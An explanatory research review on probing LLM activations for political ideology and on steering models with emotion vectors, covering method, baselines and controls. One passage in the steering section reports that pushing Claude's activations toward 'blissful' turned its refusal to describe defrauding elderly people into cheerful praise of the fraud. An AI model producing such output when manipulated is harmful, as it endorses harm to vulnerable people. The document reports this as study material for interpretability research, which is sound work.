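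The team tried seven values of λ and chose 1. In Llama, the best head scored 0.818 with no penalty, 0.854 with λ = 1 and 0.843 with λ = 1,000, so the choice mattered little. The penalty is less important here than for a probe on the whole residual stream, because 276 lawmakers are enough to determine a single head's 128 weights.

### How well the probes predict

| Spearman correlation | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
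|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| 400 news outlets, 32 heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The correlations for single heads have a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the ranking of the three models means little. Party membership accounts for much of the size of these correlations. A probe that put every Democrat to the left of every Republican, but ordered members at random within each party, would have a correlation of about 0.75 if the parties were equally large.

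Many or most heads between about layers 10 and 20 scored around 0.8. The best head was in layer 15 of 32 in Llama and layer 16 in Mistral. Vicuna's best head was later, in layer 24, and half of its top ten were in layer 22 or later. Averaging the predictions of several heads helped slightly, but eight heads did about as well as 32. In Llama, even an average over half of the model's heads (512) scored 0.848. Information about a lawmaker's position is therefore available in many heads, not just the top-ranked one.

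The results from Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat are not independent, because both models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. Four of Vicuna's ten best heads are also among the ten best in Llama-2-7b-chat, while two random sets of ten heads would share 0.1 on average. This information apparently stayed in the same heads through two different rounds of fine-tuning. Mistral is a separate model, and Kim and colleagues also found predictive heads in the middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2b.

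### Checks on linearity

Kim and colleagues compared their linear probes with small neural networks with one hidden layer. The networks did slightly better in Vicuna, slightly worse in Mistral and about the same in Llama. These results are consistent with a linear representation, but with only 276 training examples, a flexible probe may miss a nonlinear relationship.

The team also checked whether the heads hold so much information that a probe could predict any label. When they shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15, which they describe as chance performance. Chance for a typical head is zero, but 0.15 is about what one would expect from picking the best head. With two halves of 276 lawmakers each, random correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the largest of 1,024 independent ones would be about 0.14. Picking the best head therefore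 cannot explain a correlation of 0.85.

Two other transformations of the labels are harder to interpret. One of them, cubing the scores, keeps their order, so the rank correlation barely changed, but in Llama the share of variance explained fell from 0.82 to 0.61. This could mean that the model represents the score itself rather than its cube, but a probe that mainly detected party would probably show a similar drop, because cubing can shrink the gap between parties while leaving large gaps within them. Republicans at 0.3 and 0.7 are 0.4 apart, while a typical Democrat at −0.4 and a typical Republican at 0.5 are 0.9 apart. After cubing, the two Republicans are 0.32 apart and the typical Democrat and Republican are only 0.19 apart.

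The other transformation replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between −1 and 1. The best heads still reached about 0.55, although a linear probe should do badly on such a function. Party could explain this too, because the new labels still differ by party. A Democrat at −0.4 gets sin(−4), or about 0.76, and a Republican at 0.5 gets sin(5), or about −0.96. A probe can therefore predict the labels fairly well without representing the sine curve.

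### Transfer to news outlets and foreign parties

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models may have memorized some of them. To test whether the probes had captured something more general, Kim and colleagues applied the trained probes to 400 popular US news outlets. The prompt asked for a statement from a news source and began the reply with "[outlet] reported that". The researchers took the true positions from Ad Fontes Media, which rates news sources. At least three analysts rate each article, with the left, center and right equally represented, and the company combines the article ratings into a score for the outlet.

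Without retraining, the average of the 32 best heads ranked the outlets with correlations of 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720. Outlets have no roll-call record and don't belong to a party in Congress, so a memorized table of DW-NOMINATE scores could not produce this result. The direction must at least represent association with one side of American politics. But a rank correlation ignores any constant shift, so the result does not show that centrist outlets score near zero.

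The same probes worked less well abroad. In Llama, their predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with the left-right positions that the Manifesto Project, a research group that codes election programs, had assigned to 411 parties. The correlation was 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries. The model may encode less information about parties in those countries, or left and right may divide over different issues there. Each country's correlation is also based on few parties.

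### Reading an essay token by token

Computing θ · x requires only an activation, so the probe can score any text. Kim and colleagues had Mistral write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, and applied the probe for one of the model's best heads after every token. A statement that a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body scored as liberal, and a statement that immigration can cause problems scored as conservative. They present these scores as illustrations and leave systematic evaluation to later work.

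One of the liberal passages reports what supporters of immigration argue. The probe therefore seems to follow the viewpoint the text is describing at that moment, even when the essay does not endorse it. The emotion vectors in Claude similarly follow whichever character's emotion is relevant to the current phrase. Anyone using such a probe to monitor a model for bias would need to separate the arguments the model reports from its own.

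The zero point is also unreliable. The team collected 90 essays from each model without assigning a viewpoint and averaged the readings over 96 heads. The averages were all slightly conservative, at 0.054 for Llama, 0.048 for Vicuna and 0.143 for Mistral. But when GPT-4o rated the models' unsteered statements on the same nine issues, it placed all three on the liberal side. Mistral's readings also had a standard deviation of 0.649, nearly twice that of the other two models. The researchers attribute this to more diverse perspectives, but it could equally be noise, since the probe learned from a single position in a single template.

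Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found a larger offset with a probe trained on tweets by members of Congress. The probe's scores averaged −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 84 open-ended prompts averaged 0.169, further right than the average Republican tweet. The prompts ranged from abortion to how to cook a steak, and Tam judged the replies to be balanced. Prompts differ from tweets in format and purpose, which could shift all their activations along the direction for non-political reasons. A safer measure is the difference between a text's score and the average score of neutral texts in the same format.

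### Named speakers or labeled statements

The main alternative to prompting with names is to collect texts that take a side. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative statements. For each attention head in Llama 3.1-8B, they took the difference of means between the two classes and scaled it to length 1. They also trained a probe on each head, but only to choose which heads to use for steering. The best probe, in layer 30 of 32, classified 90 percent of the statements correctly. That layer is much later than those of the best heads for names in Llama 2, but both the model and the material are different. With a name, the model has to retrieve information about the person, whereas the political side of a statement is clear from its wording.

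Names are practical because each comes with a numerical score, so nobody has to read and score texts, and the fixed template holds topic and style constant. But the method works only for people the model has information about, and it has far more about a party leader than a first-term representative. A name also indicates the person's party, home state and probable gender, and a probe could use any of these instead of ideology.

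Statements are closer to what a model reads and writes, and the people who wrote them need not be famous. But liberal and conservative statements may also differ in topic and style. If the liberal statements mention climate change more often and the conservative ones mention the border more often, the difference of means will partly be a direction for climate change versus borders. Writing both sides of every issue would cancel out the difference in topic, as using the same 100 topics for every emotion did for the Claude stories.

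Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, use pairs of opposed statements, which they wrote from the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. To ensure contrast, they kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.15. But two opposite statements about the same tax usually have similar embeddings, so this filter may have removed the best-matched pairs and kept those that also differ in topic.

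Tweets by politicians fall in between. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained the tweet probe on 190,491 posts by sitting members of Congress, labeled by party, and argues that vote scores contain no information about how partisans talk. That is a good reason to prefer tweets for studying generated text, but party labels don't show which members are moderate. Because each member contributes hundreds of tweets on average, the test data should come from members who are not in the training data. Otherwise, the probe can succeed by recognizing an author's habits.

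| Study | Material | Label | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 552 names | DW-NOMINATE score | ridge regression weights |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 2,560 statements | liberal or conservative | difference of means |
| Nadeem and colleagues | opposed statements | side of the pair | logistic regression weights |
| Tam | 190,491 tweets | party | logistic regression weights |

As the table shows, a researcher could apply either estimator to any of these datasets. Fitting a direction on names and testing it on statements, and then doing the reverse, would show how much the two kinds of material have in common.

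### Why a regression and an average disagree

Even on the same activations, a regression weight and a difference of means are usually different vectors. Suppose that a model has two features. Feature 1 rises when a text is conservative and also when it is angry, while feature 2 rises only when it is angry. Four texts cover each combination once, so neither side is angrier than the other:

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
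|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, angry | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Conservative, calm | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Liberal, angry | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Liberal, calm | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The conservative texts average (1, 0) and the liberal texts (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). In this direction, the angry liberal text scores higher than the calm conservative one. A regression with labels of 1 and −1 instead gives the weights (1, −1), a direction 45 degrees from the first. Subtracting feature 2 removes the effect of anger from feature 1, which separates the two sides perfectly. Feature 2 therefore gets a weight as large in magnitude as feature 1's, even though its average is the same on both sides.

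Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this effect in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a measurement that contains no information about the classes as to the one that does. They call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data, and distinguish it from a pattern, which describes how the data change with the signal. With two classes, the pattern is the difference between the class means.

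Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the activations turns it into a pattern, up to length. In the example above, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). When the label is a number, as in the DW-NOMINATE study, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) gives the pattern as

a ∝ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. This makes it possible to compute the counterpart of a difference of means without dividing the lawmakers into two groups.

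The gap between the two estimators can be large. In the tweet study, Tam measured how often a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one. At layer 18, this happened 94.5 percent of the time with the regression weights and 71.5 percent with the difference of means. Tam concludes that the partisan representation has more than one dimension, but unrelated variation that overlaps with the political signal is enough to produce such a gap. In the four texts, politics affects only one feature, yet the figures are 100 and 75 percent.

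The penalty λ determines where a ridge probe falls between the two. In the example, the weights are proportional to (16 + λ, −16), so they point along (1, −1) when λ is 0 and along (2, −1) when λ is 16, and their direction approaches (1, 0) as λ grows. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes without a penalty favor directions that the model does not use. One of its tests, on the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B, copies the value along a direction from a prompt about one person into a prompt about another and checks whether the decade the model predicts changes to match. A study should therefore report λ along with the scale of its activations, since the same λ has a weaker effect on larger activations.

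The regression weights are the natural choice for detecting political content. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three ways of obtaining political directions and found that linear probes detected political positions most consistently. The evidence favors the difference of means for changing the output. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studied true and false statements, found that the difference of means classified them about as accurately as logistic regression and had more influence on what the model wrote. Kim and colleagues nevertheless steered with their regression weights.

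The choice also affects comparisons between political and emotion directions. Of the four texts, the angry ones average (2, 2) and the calm ones (−2, −2), so the difference of means for anger points along (1, 1). Its cosine with the political difference of means is 0.71. The regression weights for anger point along (0, 1), and their cosine with the political regression weights is −0.71. The cosine between the political regression weights and the difference of means for anger is 0. All three values come from the same texts, in which politics and anger are unrelated. Emotion vectors are usually differences of means, so they should be compared with a political direction computed the same way. Even then, a high cosine would show only that the two concepts affect some of the same features, not that one side's texts are angrier than the other's.

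## Checking what a political probe has learned

A correlation of about 0.85 between a probe's predictions and DW-NOMINATE scores shows that the model's activations contain information related to how lawmakers vote. The probe may not be detecting left-right position itself, because several other things vary with position and a probe could score well by detecting any of them.

| What the probe may detect | How it could produce a high score | Test |
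|---|---|---|
| Party membership | the two parties hardly overlap on the scale | compute the correlation within each party |
| Facts linked to a name | home state, gender or reputation can indicate party | put the same names in a nonpolitical prompt, and try names from outside politics |
| Topic | each side writes more about some subjects | test on topics left out of training |
| Style | each side's texts may differ in format or tone | rewrite both sides' texts in one format |

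Party and name matter most for probes trained on lawmakers' names. Topic and style matter most for probes trained on statements or tweets.

### How far party alone goes

Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican. If the true ranks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12, and the average rank is 1/4 for Democrats and 3/4 for Republicans.

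A probe that puts the parties in the right order but ranks members at random within each party produces ranks that also have a variance of 1/12. Its ranks are related to the true ranks only through the party averages, which lie 1/4 on either side of the middle:

covariance = (1/4)² = 1/16

ρ = (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75

A probe that outputs only the party gives all Democrats the same rank, 1/4, and all Republicans the same rank, 3/4. The covariance is still 1/16, but the variance of the probe's ranks is now only 1/16:

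ρ = (1/16) / √(1/12 × 1/16) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87

The parties do not need to be exactly equal. With a 55–45 split, the two values are 0.74 and 0.86.

The best head that Kim and colleagues found in Llama 2 reached 0.854, so a list of each lawmaker's party would order the DW-NOMINATE scores about as well as the probe. But a linear probe gives nearly every lawmaker a different score, so 0.75 is the fairer baseline. If the probe separates the parties completely, and the rank correlation within each party is r, then

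ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

A total of 0.854 implies that r is about 0.42. If the probe places some members on the wrong side, r would have to be higher to give the same total. The probe therefore probably contains some information about who is moderate and who is extreme. However, the total depends little on this information, since under the formula a probe that put every member on the correct side but ordered the members within each party exactly backwards would still score 0.5.

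Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji, who repeated their design, reports a correlation within each party, and Nourji lists analyses that control for party among the checks still needed. The closest published figures concern a model's answers, not its activations. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) derives ideology scores from ChatGPT's comparisons of pairs of senators. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. They accounted for 94 percent of the variance across the whole Senate but only 42 percent among Republicans. Random variation in ChatGPT's answers cannot explain this drop, because scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.997 or more.

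Researchers could compute the within-party correlations from the probing studies' existing activations and scores. A stricter test would train the probe only on Democrats and check whether it ranks Republicans correctly. The training data would then contain only one party, so the probe could not learn to distinguish the parties from it.

### The same names in a spelling task

Nourji probed three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control for the name. For the control, Nourji prompted the model to reverse the characters in a lawmaker's name and output only the result, which requires no political knowledge, but still trained the probes on the lawmakers' real DW-NOMINATE scores.

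| Best head's Spearman correlation | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, political prompt | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 116th Congress, name reversal | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| 106th to 108th Congresses, political prompt | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Most of the signal survives in the spelling task, so the models retrieve political information about a name even when they have no use for it. The control scores are also close to what party alone would give. If a probe assigns a share q of lawmakers to the correct party and knows nothing else, its correlation is

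ρ = 0.75 × (2q − 1)

The scores of 0.682 and 0.692 correspond to getting the party right for about 95 or 96 percent of lawmakers. Llama 2's 0.771 is slightly above the 0.75 that would come from knowing every lawmaker's party.

The political prompt adds 0.08 to 0.20. Political framing may lead the model to retrieve more detail about each person, but the prompts differ in other ways. The political prompt contains the name twice, and Nourji recorded the activation two words after the second mention. The reversal prompt contains the name once, followed by a further instruction. A closer control would keep the ending "In 2019, [name] said that" and ask for a statement about the weather.

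The control also doesn't show why the name matters. The model may have learned how a lawmaker votes, or only the lawmaker's party. The name could also help even if the model has learned nothing about the person. For instance, most women in the 116th Congress were Democrats, so a first name that indicates gender also gives some information about party. Nourji suggests adding names of people who are not politicians. If the probe gave unknown women lower scores than unknown men, it would be relying partly on gender.

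### What the European Parliament adds

For Europe, Nourji used scores for 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries, which Hix, Noury and Roland had computed from roll-call votes. The prompt differed only in the year and the words "a politician in the European Parliament". Nourji trained new probes on these members, so the lower correlations cannot be due to applying a direction learned from American politicians to European ones.

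The age of the data is not the main cause either, because results for members of the US Congress from the same years were close to those for the 116th Congress. Nourji suggests that European members appear less often in English text, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that the European left-right dimension may differ from the American one that dominates the training data. More multilingual training might explain Llama 3.1's better result, but Qwen 2.5 has similarly broad language coverage and did much worse.

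The party calculation suggests that the models lack even basic information about many of these politicians. A probe would reach a correlation of 0.415 by placing 78 percent of members in the correct half of the chamber and ordering them at random within each half. If a model encodes each politician's party, having more than two parties should make a high score easier to reach. With k equally sized, fully separated groups in the right order, and random order within each group, the correlation is 1 − 1/k², or 0.89 for three groups and 0.94 for four. Real European groups overlap and differ in size, so these values are rough upper limits, but the observed scores are far below them.

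The probes also generalized less well. For the best head, the correlation was 0.075 to 0.169 higher on members used for training than on held-out members, compared with 0.010 to 0.023 higher in the 116th Congress.

Nourji then asked whether the same attention heads are informative about both legislatures. For each model, Nourji computed the rank correlation, across all heads, between scores for the US Congress and scores for the European Parliament.

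| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 116th Congress and earlier Congresses | 0.95–0.99 |
| 116th Congress and European Parliament | 0.85–0.92 |
| either legislature and the name-reversal control | 0.48–0.62 |
| rankings from shuffled scores | below 0.25 |

Nourji interprets this as a partially shared structure for political ideology, and leaves open whether the models use it when generating text. The result supports the claim that similar heads carry the information, but doesn't show that they carry it along the same direction. A head's output has many dimensions, so the American and European directions could be perpendicular within the same head and still both predict well. Applying the American probe to European members without retraining would test this, as would computing the cosine between the two probes' weights.

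The wording of the prompts may also explain much of the similarity. The European condition uses nearly the same prompt as the 116th Congress condition, and its head ranking is closer to that of the Congress than the reversal control's is, even though the reversal control uses the same people and scores as the Congress and the European condition does not. Some heads may move any information about a named person to the end of "[name] said that", in which case they would rank highly for a politician's age as well as ideology. Testing a name-reversal prompt with European names and training probes for an attribute unrelated to politics would help separate these explanations.

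### Topic and style

Written texts bring different problems, because a text's topic and its political position are hard to separate. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares four sets of ideology labels for the same news articles, some from people and some from language models. It finds that sentiment toward a topic affects the label an article receives, and that this effect is largely shared across the four sets. For public health topics, it was significant in all four. A probe trained on such labels could therefore succeed by combining features for topic and positive or negative tone.

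A political probe's sensitivity to topic and tone is only partly a flaw, because opposing a public health measure, for example, can be a political position. Removing all information about topic and tone would make the probe miss some of what people mean by ideology. A better approach is to test the probe on topics absent from its training data. A probe trained on statements about taxes and guns cannot rely on the vocabulary of those topics to sort statements about abortion.

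Tam found that style affected the score in one case. Tam trained a sparse autoencoder to find out why the tweet probe had placed Llama 3.1's activations so far to the right. The autoencoder, a neural network, rewrote each activation as a sum of 64 directions chosen from a dictionary of 32,768. On 83 of the 84 open-ended prompts, the same direction contributed most to the score, and it seemed to represent format. The tweets that activated it most had numbered items, lettered sub-points and citations, and covered subjects from fentanyl to Afghanistan. Eighteen of them came from Republicans and two from Democrats. Five directions with recognizable policy content were inactive on every prompt.

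Style explains only part of the offset. The format direction adds about 0.03 to an average score of 0.169. Tam reports that this is 79 percent of the net contribution of the dictionary's directions, but that net contribution is only 0.041, the difference between rightward contributions of 0.232 and leftward ones of 0.191. The largest part of the offset, 0.114, comes from a constant term in the autoencoder. Tam interprets this term as the average position of congressional tweets, but that is hard to reconcile with the tweet scores, because the average over all tweets cannot be higher than the Republican average of 0.080.

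Style could also help explain why the probe does better than the model's own answers. When Tam asked the model to name the party behind a tweet, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, while the probe correctly ranked 94.5 percent of pairs of tweets from opposite parties. These are different measures, and many tweets have no political content, but Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than its answers show. The probe may instead have used its many labeled tweets to learn formatting habits that happen to differ between the parties in this collection. The model may represent those habits without linking them to politics. Rewriting all the tweets in a plain, uniform style and scoring them again would show how much of the probe's performance depends on format.

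### Four left-right directions instead of one

The tests so far assume a single left-right position. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* divides it into four dimensions. Its dataset has about 10,000 statements on 17 topics, with a left and a right version for each topic.

| Dimension | Left | Right | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | jobs, taxes, banking |
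| Diplomatic | globe | nation | immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | liberty | authority | guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | progress | tradition | religion, education, culture |

The researchers extracted a direction for each dimension in eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They used three methods and took the best layer for each. Averaged over the four dimensions, linear probes identified which side a statement took with 92 to 96 percent accuracy, depending on the model. The difference of means reached 64 to 92 percent. The first principal component of the differences between paired statements reached 50 to 84 percent, so in the weakest model it did no better than guessing.

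A single left-right probe also did fairly well on held-out statements of the same kind, so the four probes' high accuracy does not show that four directions are needed. The best evidence in the study for more than one dimension comes from two public political quizzes. On their questions, the single probe became less accurate in Llama3-8B, while the four separate probes remained accurate. But one of the quizzes, Eight Values, is also the source of the four dimensions, which gives the separate probes an advantage.

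The study also reports that the vectors for a left-leaning and a right-leaning concept had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 of Llama3-8B and −0.17 at layer 28. The researchers describe the first value as a confusion of left and right that their method resolves in deeper layers, but they used the same method at both layers, so the change must come from the model. They also computed these vectors with principal components, the least accurate of the three methods. Because left and right statements nearly overlap in early layers, the largest component there may represent something that all the statement pairs share, such as sentence form, and the 0.85 correlation would then be weak evidence about how the model represents political concepts.

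A more plausible sign of several dimensions appears at layer 20, where pro-market statements mix more with statements supporting civil liberty than other right-leaning statements do. Libertarians hold both positions, but a single left-right axis would put those positions at opposite ends. One could measure how separate the dimensions are by training a probe on economic statements and testing it on statements about civil liberties. Accuracy near 95 percent would suggest one shared direction, and accuracy near 50 percent would suggest unrelated ones.

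### Where the center falls

Most of these datasets have only two sides, so they cannot show whether the model represents positions in between. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) used tweets that annotators had labeled left, center or right on twelve subjects. They applied PCA to the activations at layer 28 of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and plotted the results for globalization and the economy. In both models, the three groups were roughly in the expected order along one main direction. The center tweets formed a denser band perpendicular to it, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty around the midpoint.

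A graded scale would produce this order, but so could two separate features, one for left-wing content and one for right-wing content. A tweet that activates neither feature would land in the middle, whether its author is a moderate or has expressed no opinion. Distinguishing the two explanations would require tweets that vary in degree within each side, such as mildly and strongly left-wing ones.

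The groups also overlap considerably. Xia and colleagues trained a small linear correction to the models' answers, using 20 percent of the labeled tweets for each subject. Accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent in Qwen and from 47 to 67 percent in Llama, but about a third of the tweets were still misclassified. Without the correction, Qwen labeled almost every tweet as left, so its answers did not reflect the order in its activations.

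### Economic and cultural axes in Europe

European political scientists often place parties on two axes, one for economic policy and one for cultural issues. The cultural axis, known as GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) placed language models on these axes by having them vote on 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They fitted a regression that predicts experts' ratings of the parties from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression recovered at least 81 percent of the variance in the ratings.

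In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, in the same range as progressive parties such as D66 and GroenLinks-PvdA. On the cultural axis, those parties scored 1 to 2, while the models scored 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats. One left-right score would hide this difference. The models' positions may partly reflect inconsistent voting, because a model that voted almost at random would tend to score near the middle of both expert scales, which run from 0 to 10. The study also measures only the models' answers, so it does not show whether their activations have separate economic and cultural directions.

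### Why American data favor a single dimension

In the US Congress, a lawmaker's economic and cultural positions usually go together. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of political divisions among users who rate notes on the social network X, cites research on roll-call votes to warn that one dimension can fit votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showed in 2014 that this happens when parties are strongly polarized and votes line up along the party split. Hix, Noury and Roland found that the number of dimensions varies between legislatures and periods.

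The same problem affects probes. Suppose a model represents economic and cultural views along two perpendicular directions, each running from −1 (left) to 1 (right). We train a probe on a Congress in which each member's economic position equals their cultural position. Nothing in the data favors either direction, so a ridge regression with a small penalty weights them equally, and its score is close to the average of the two positions.

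| Person | Economic | Cultural | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Democrat | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Typical Republican | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centrist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economically left, culturally conservative | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe orders the members of this Congress perfectly, so a nonlinear probe could not do better. Even PCA, which uses no labels, would find only one axis, because all the members' activations lie on one line. The model's second dimension would show up only if the data included someone like the person in the last row, whom the probe cannot distinguish from a centrist.

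A probe trained on one score per lawmaker always returns one direction, so its success cannot show how many dimensions the model uses to represent political positions. The model may use only one. Americans who write about politics tend to hold consistently liberal or consistently conservative positions across issues, and a network trained on their text could learn each combination as part of a single concept. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a linear scale may work less well in less polarized countries, and suggest describing positions there as mixtures of several extreme viewpoints.

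Telling these possibilities apart requires people or parties whose economic and cultural positions diverge. One could train two probes on the names of European parties, one to predict experts' economic ratings and the other to predict their cultural ratings, and test both on held-out parties that combine left-wing economics with cultural conservatism. The Political Compass website describes France's National Front in roughly this way, as a party known as far right that supports left-leaning economic policies. The two probes should place such parties at about the same point if the model has only one left-right dimension, but if it has two, the economic probe should place them on the left and the cultural probe on the right.

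## Steering outputs along an emotion direction

Steering tests whether an emotion direction can affect a model's output, which a probe alone cannot show.

### The size of the push

With the strength scaled to the length of the activations, the steering formula becomes

h′ = h + s · L · v/‖v‖

where v is the emotion vector, s is the steering strength and L is a typical activation length. A negative s pushes away from the emotion.

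Studies define L differently. Sofroniew and colleagues use the average activation length at the steered layer. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, use the root mean square length over neutral passages. Khan and colleagues use each token's own activation length, so every token gets the same relative push. With a fixed L, a token whose activation is half the typical length gets twice the typical relative push.

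A raw strength such as the 4.0 in *Under Pressure* (2026) is hard to compare with these fractions. Sun and colleagues needed about seven times as much strength to get comparable changes in behavior in two Qwen3 models as in Llama 3.1-8B, which may only mean that Qwen3's activations have larger norms. They also steer at every layer, so the changes to the activations accumulate, whereas Berg and Kaiser steer at one layer. Studies should therefore report the layers and tokens steered as well as the strength.

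### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Let a be the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation, and c the cosine between the activation and the emotion direction before steering. Then

new length / old length = √(1 + 2ac + a²)

new cosine = (c + a) / √(1 + 2ac + a²)

For an activation that starts perpendicular to the emotion direction (c = 0), this gives:

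| Relative push a | Length, as a multiple of the original | New cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 |

A small push turns the activation with little change in its length, while a large push mostly lengthens it. If the activation already leans toward the emotion, equal pushes in opposite directions change its length by different amounts. For example, when the cosine c between the activation and the emotion direction is 0.3, a push of 0.3 times the activation's length makes it 13 percent longer, and a push of −0.3 times its length makes it 5 percent shorter.

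Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Linear probes did almost as well when every activation had been rescaled to length 1, while probes that saw only the length were near chance. So these concepts are in the angle. The researchers then set angle and length independently:

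h′ = β‖h‖(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here v̂ and u are unit vectors: v̂ is the concept direction, and u is the direction of the rest of the activation. The number γ sets the cosine between the steered activation and v̂, and β multiplies the activation's length.

For strong steering (γ = 0.7), making the activation 20 percent longer (β = 1.2) gave the lowest perplexity of the four lengths tested in every comparison. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Compared with keeping the original length (β = 1), the increase lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. Simple addition would make an activation that started perpendicular to the steering direction 40 percent longer when rotating it to the angle set by γ = 0.7.

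Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a longer activation has more room for other information. The next block rescales its input, so β makes little difference there. Length could still matter in later layers, because adding a layer's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

### Finding a usable range

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong, so Berg and Kaiser use two automatic tests to choose the maximum strength for each model. At least 75 percent of the steered replies must be free of obvious faults, such as heavy repetition or a length of fewer than four words. The steered text must also have changed in the intended direction. To check this, they feed it back to the unsteered model and test whether the model's activations have moved along the valence direction (|t| ≥ 2).

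The steering strength is normally the largest that passes both tests in both directions. This maximum was 0.30 times the typical activation length in four models, 0.15 in Gemma-3-27B, 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 in Mistral-Small-24B. Scaling by activation length therefore doesn't make strengths equivalent across models.

Steering can make a model drift off topic even when its text stays fluent. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe defrauding elderly people while they steered the words for that activity toward "blissful". At strength 0.1, Claude declined. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote cheerfully about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud.

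Tests of unrelated abilities detect some of this damage. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on math problems stayed within 1 percent of normal up to a steering strength of 0.10, and its instruction following stayed within 2 percent up to 0.20.

Even a push that passes all these tests can be larger than any shift in normal use. *Social Priors* (2026) compared steering strength with the gap along an emotion direction between models fine-tuned to be "prosocial" and "antisocial". Pushes of up to four times that gap changed how much money the models handed over in a trust game by at most $0.13. Stronger pushes had larger effects. A large effect at high strength may therefore be poor evidence of how much the direction matters in normal use.

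### Controls of equal size

Any vector of sufficient length will disturb a model, so the effect of an emotion vector means little until researchers compare it with random vectors of the same length. Khan and colleagues did this with 50 random directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They steered the text of a tweet by 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of each token's activation length and measured

M = log P("positive") − log P("negative")

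for the model's verdict on the tweet. Their measure of the effect was half the difference between M after a push toward positive valence and M after a push away from it. This cancels any disturbance that is the same in both directions.

The raw valence vector had less effect than the strongest random direction. It beat all 50 random directions only after the researchers had cleaned it with neutral text. A vector no different from the random ones would beat all 50 by chance about one time in 51. In some other experiments, which used eight or nine random directions, that chance is about one in ten.

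Random vectors can also be a weak control, because most of them probably correspond to nothing the model represents. Berg and Kaiser therefore added vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) instead checks selectivity by steering models that process both images and text, then comparing the change in the matching emotion's probability with the average change for five other emotions. Random vectors and vectors perpendicular to the emotion vectors did not reproduce the selective effect.

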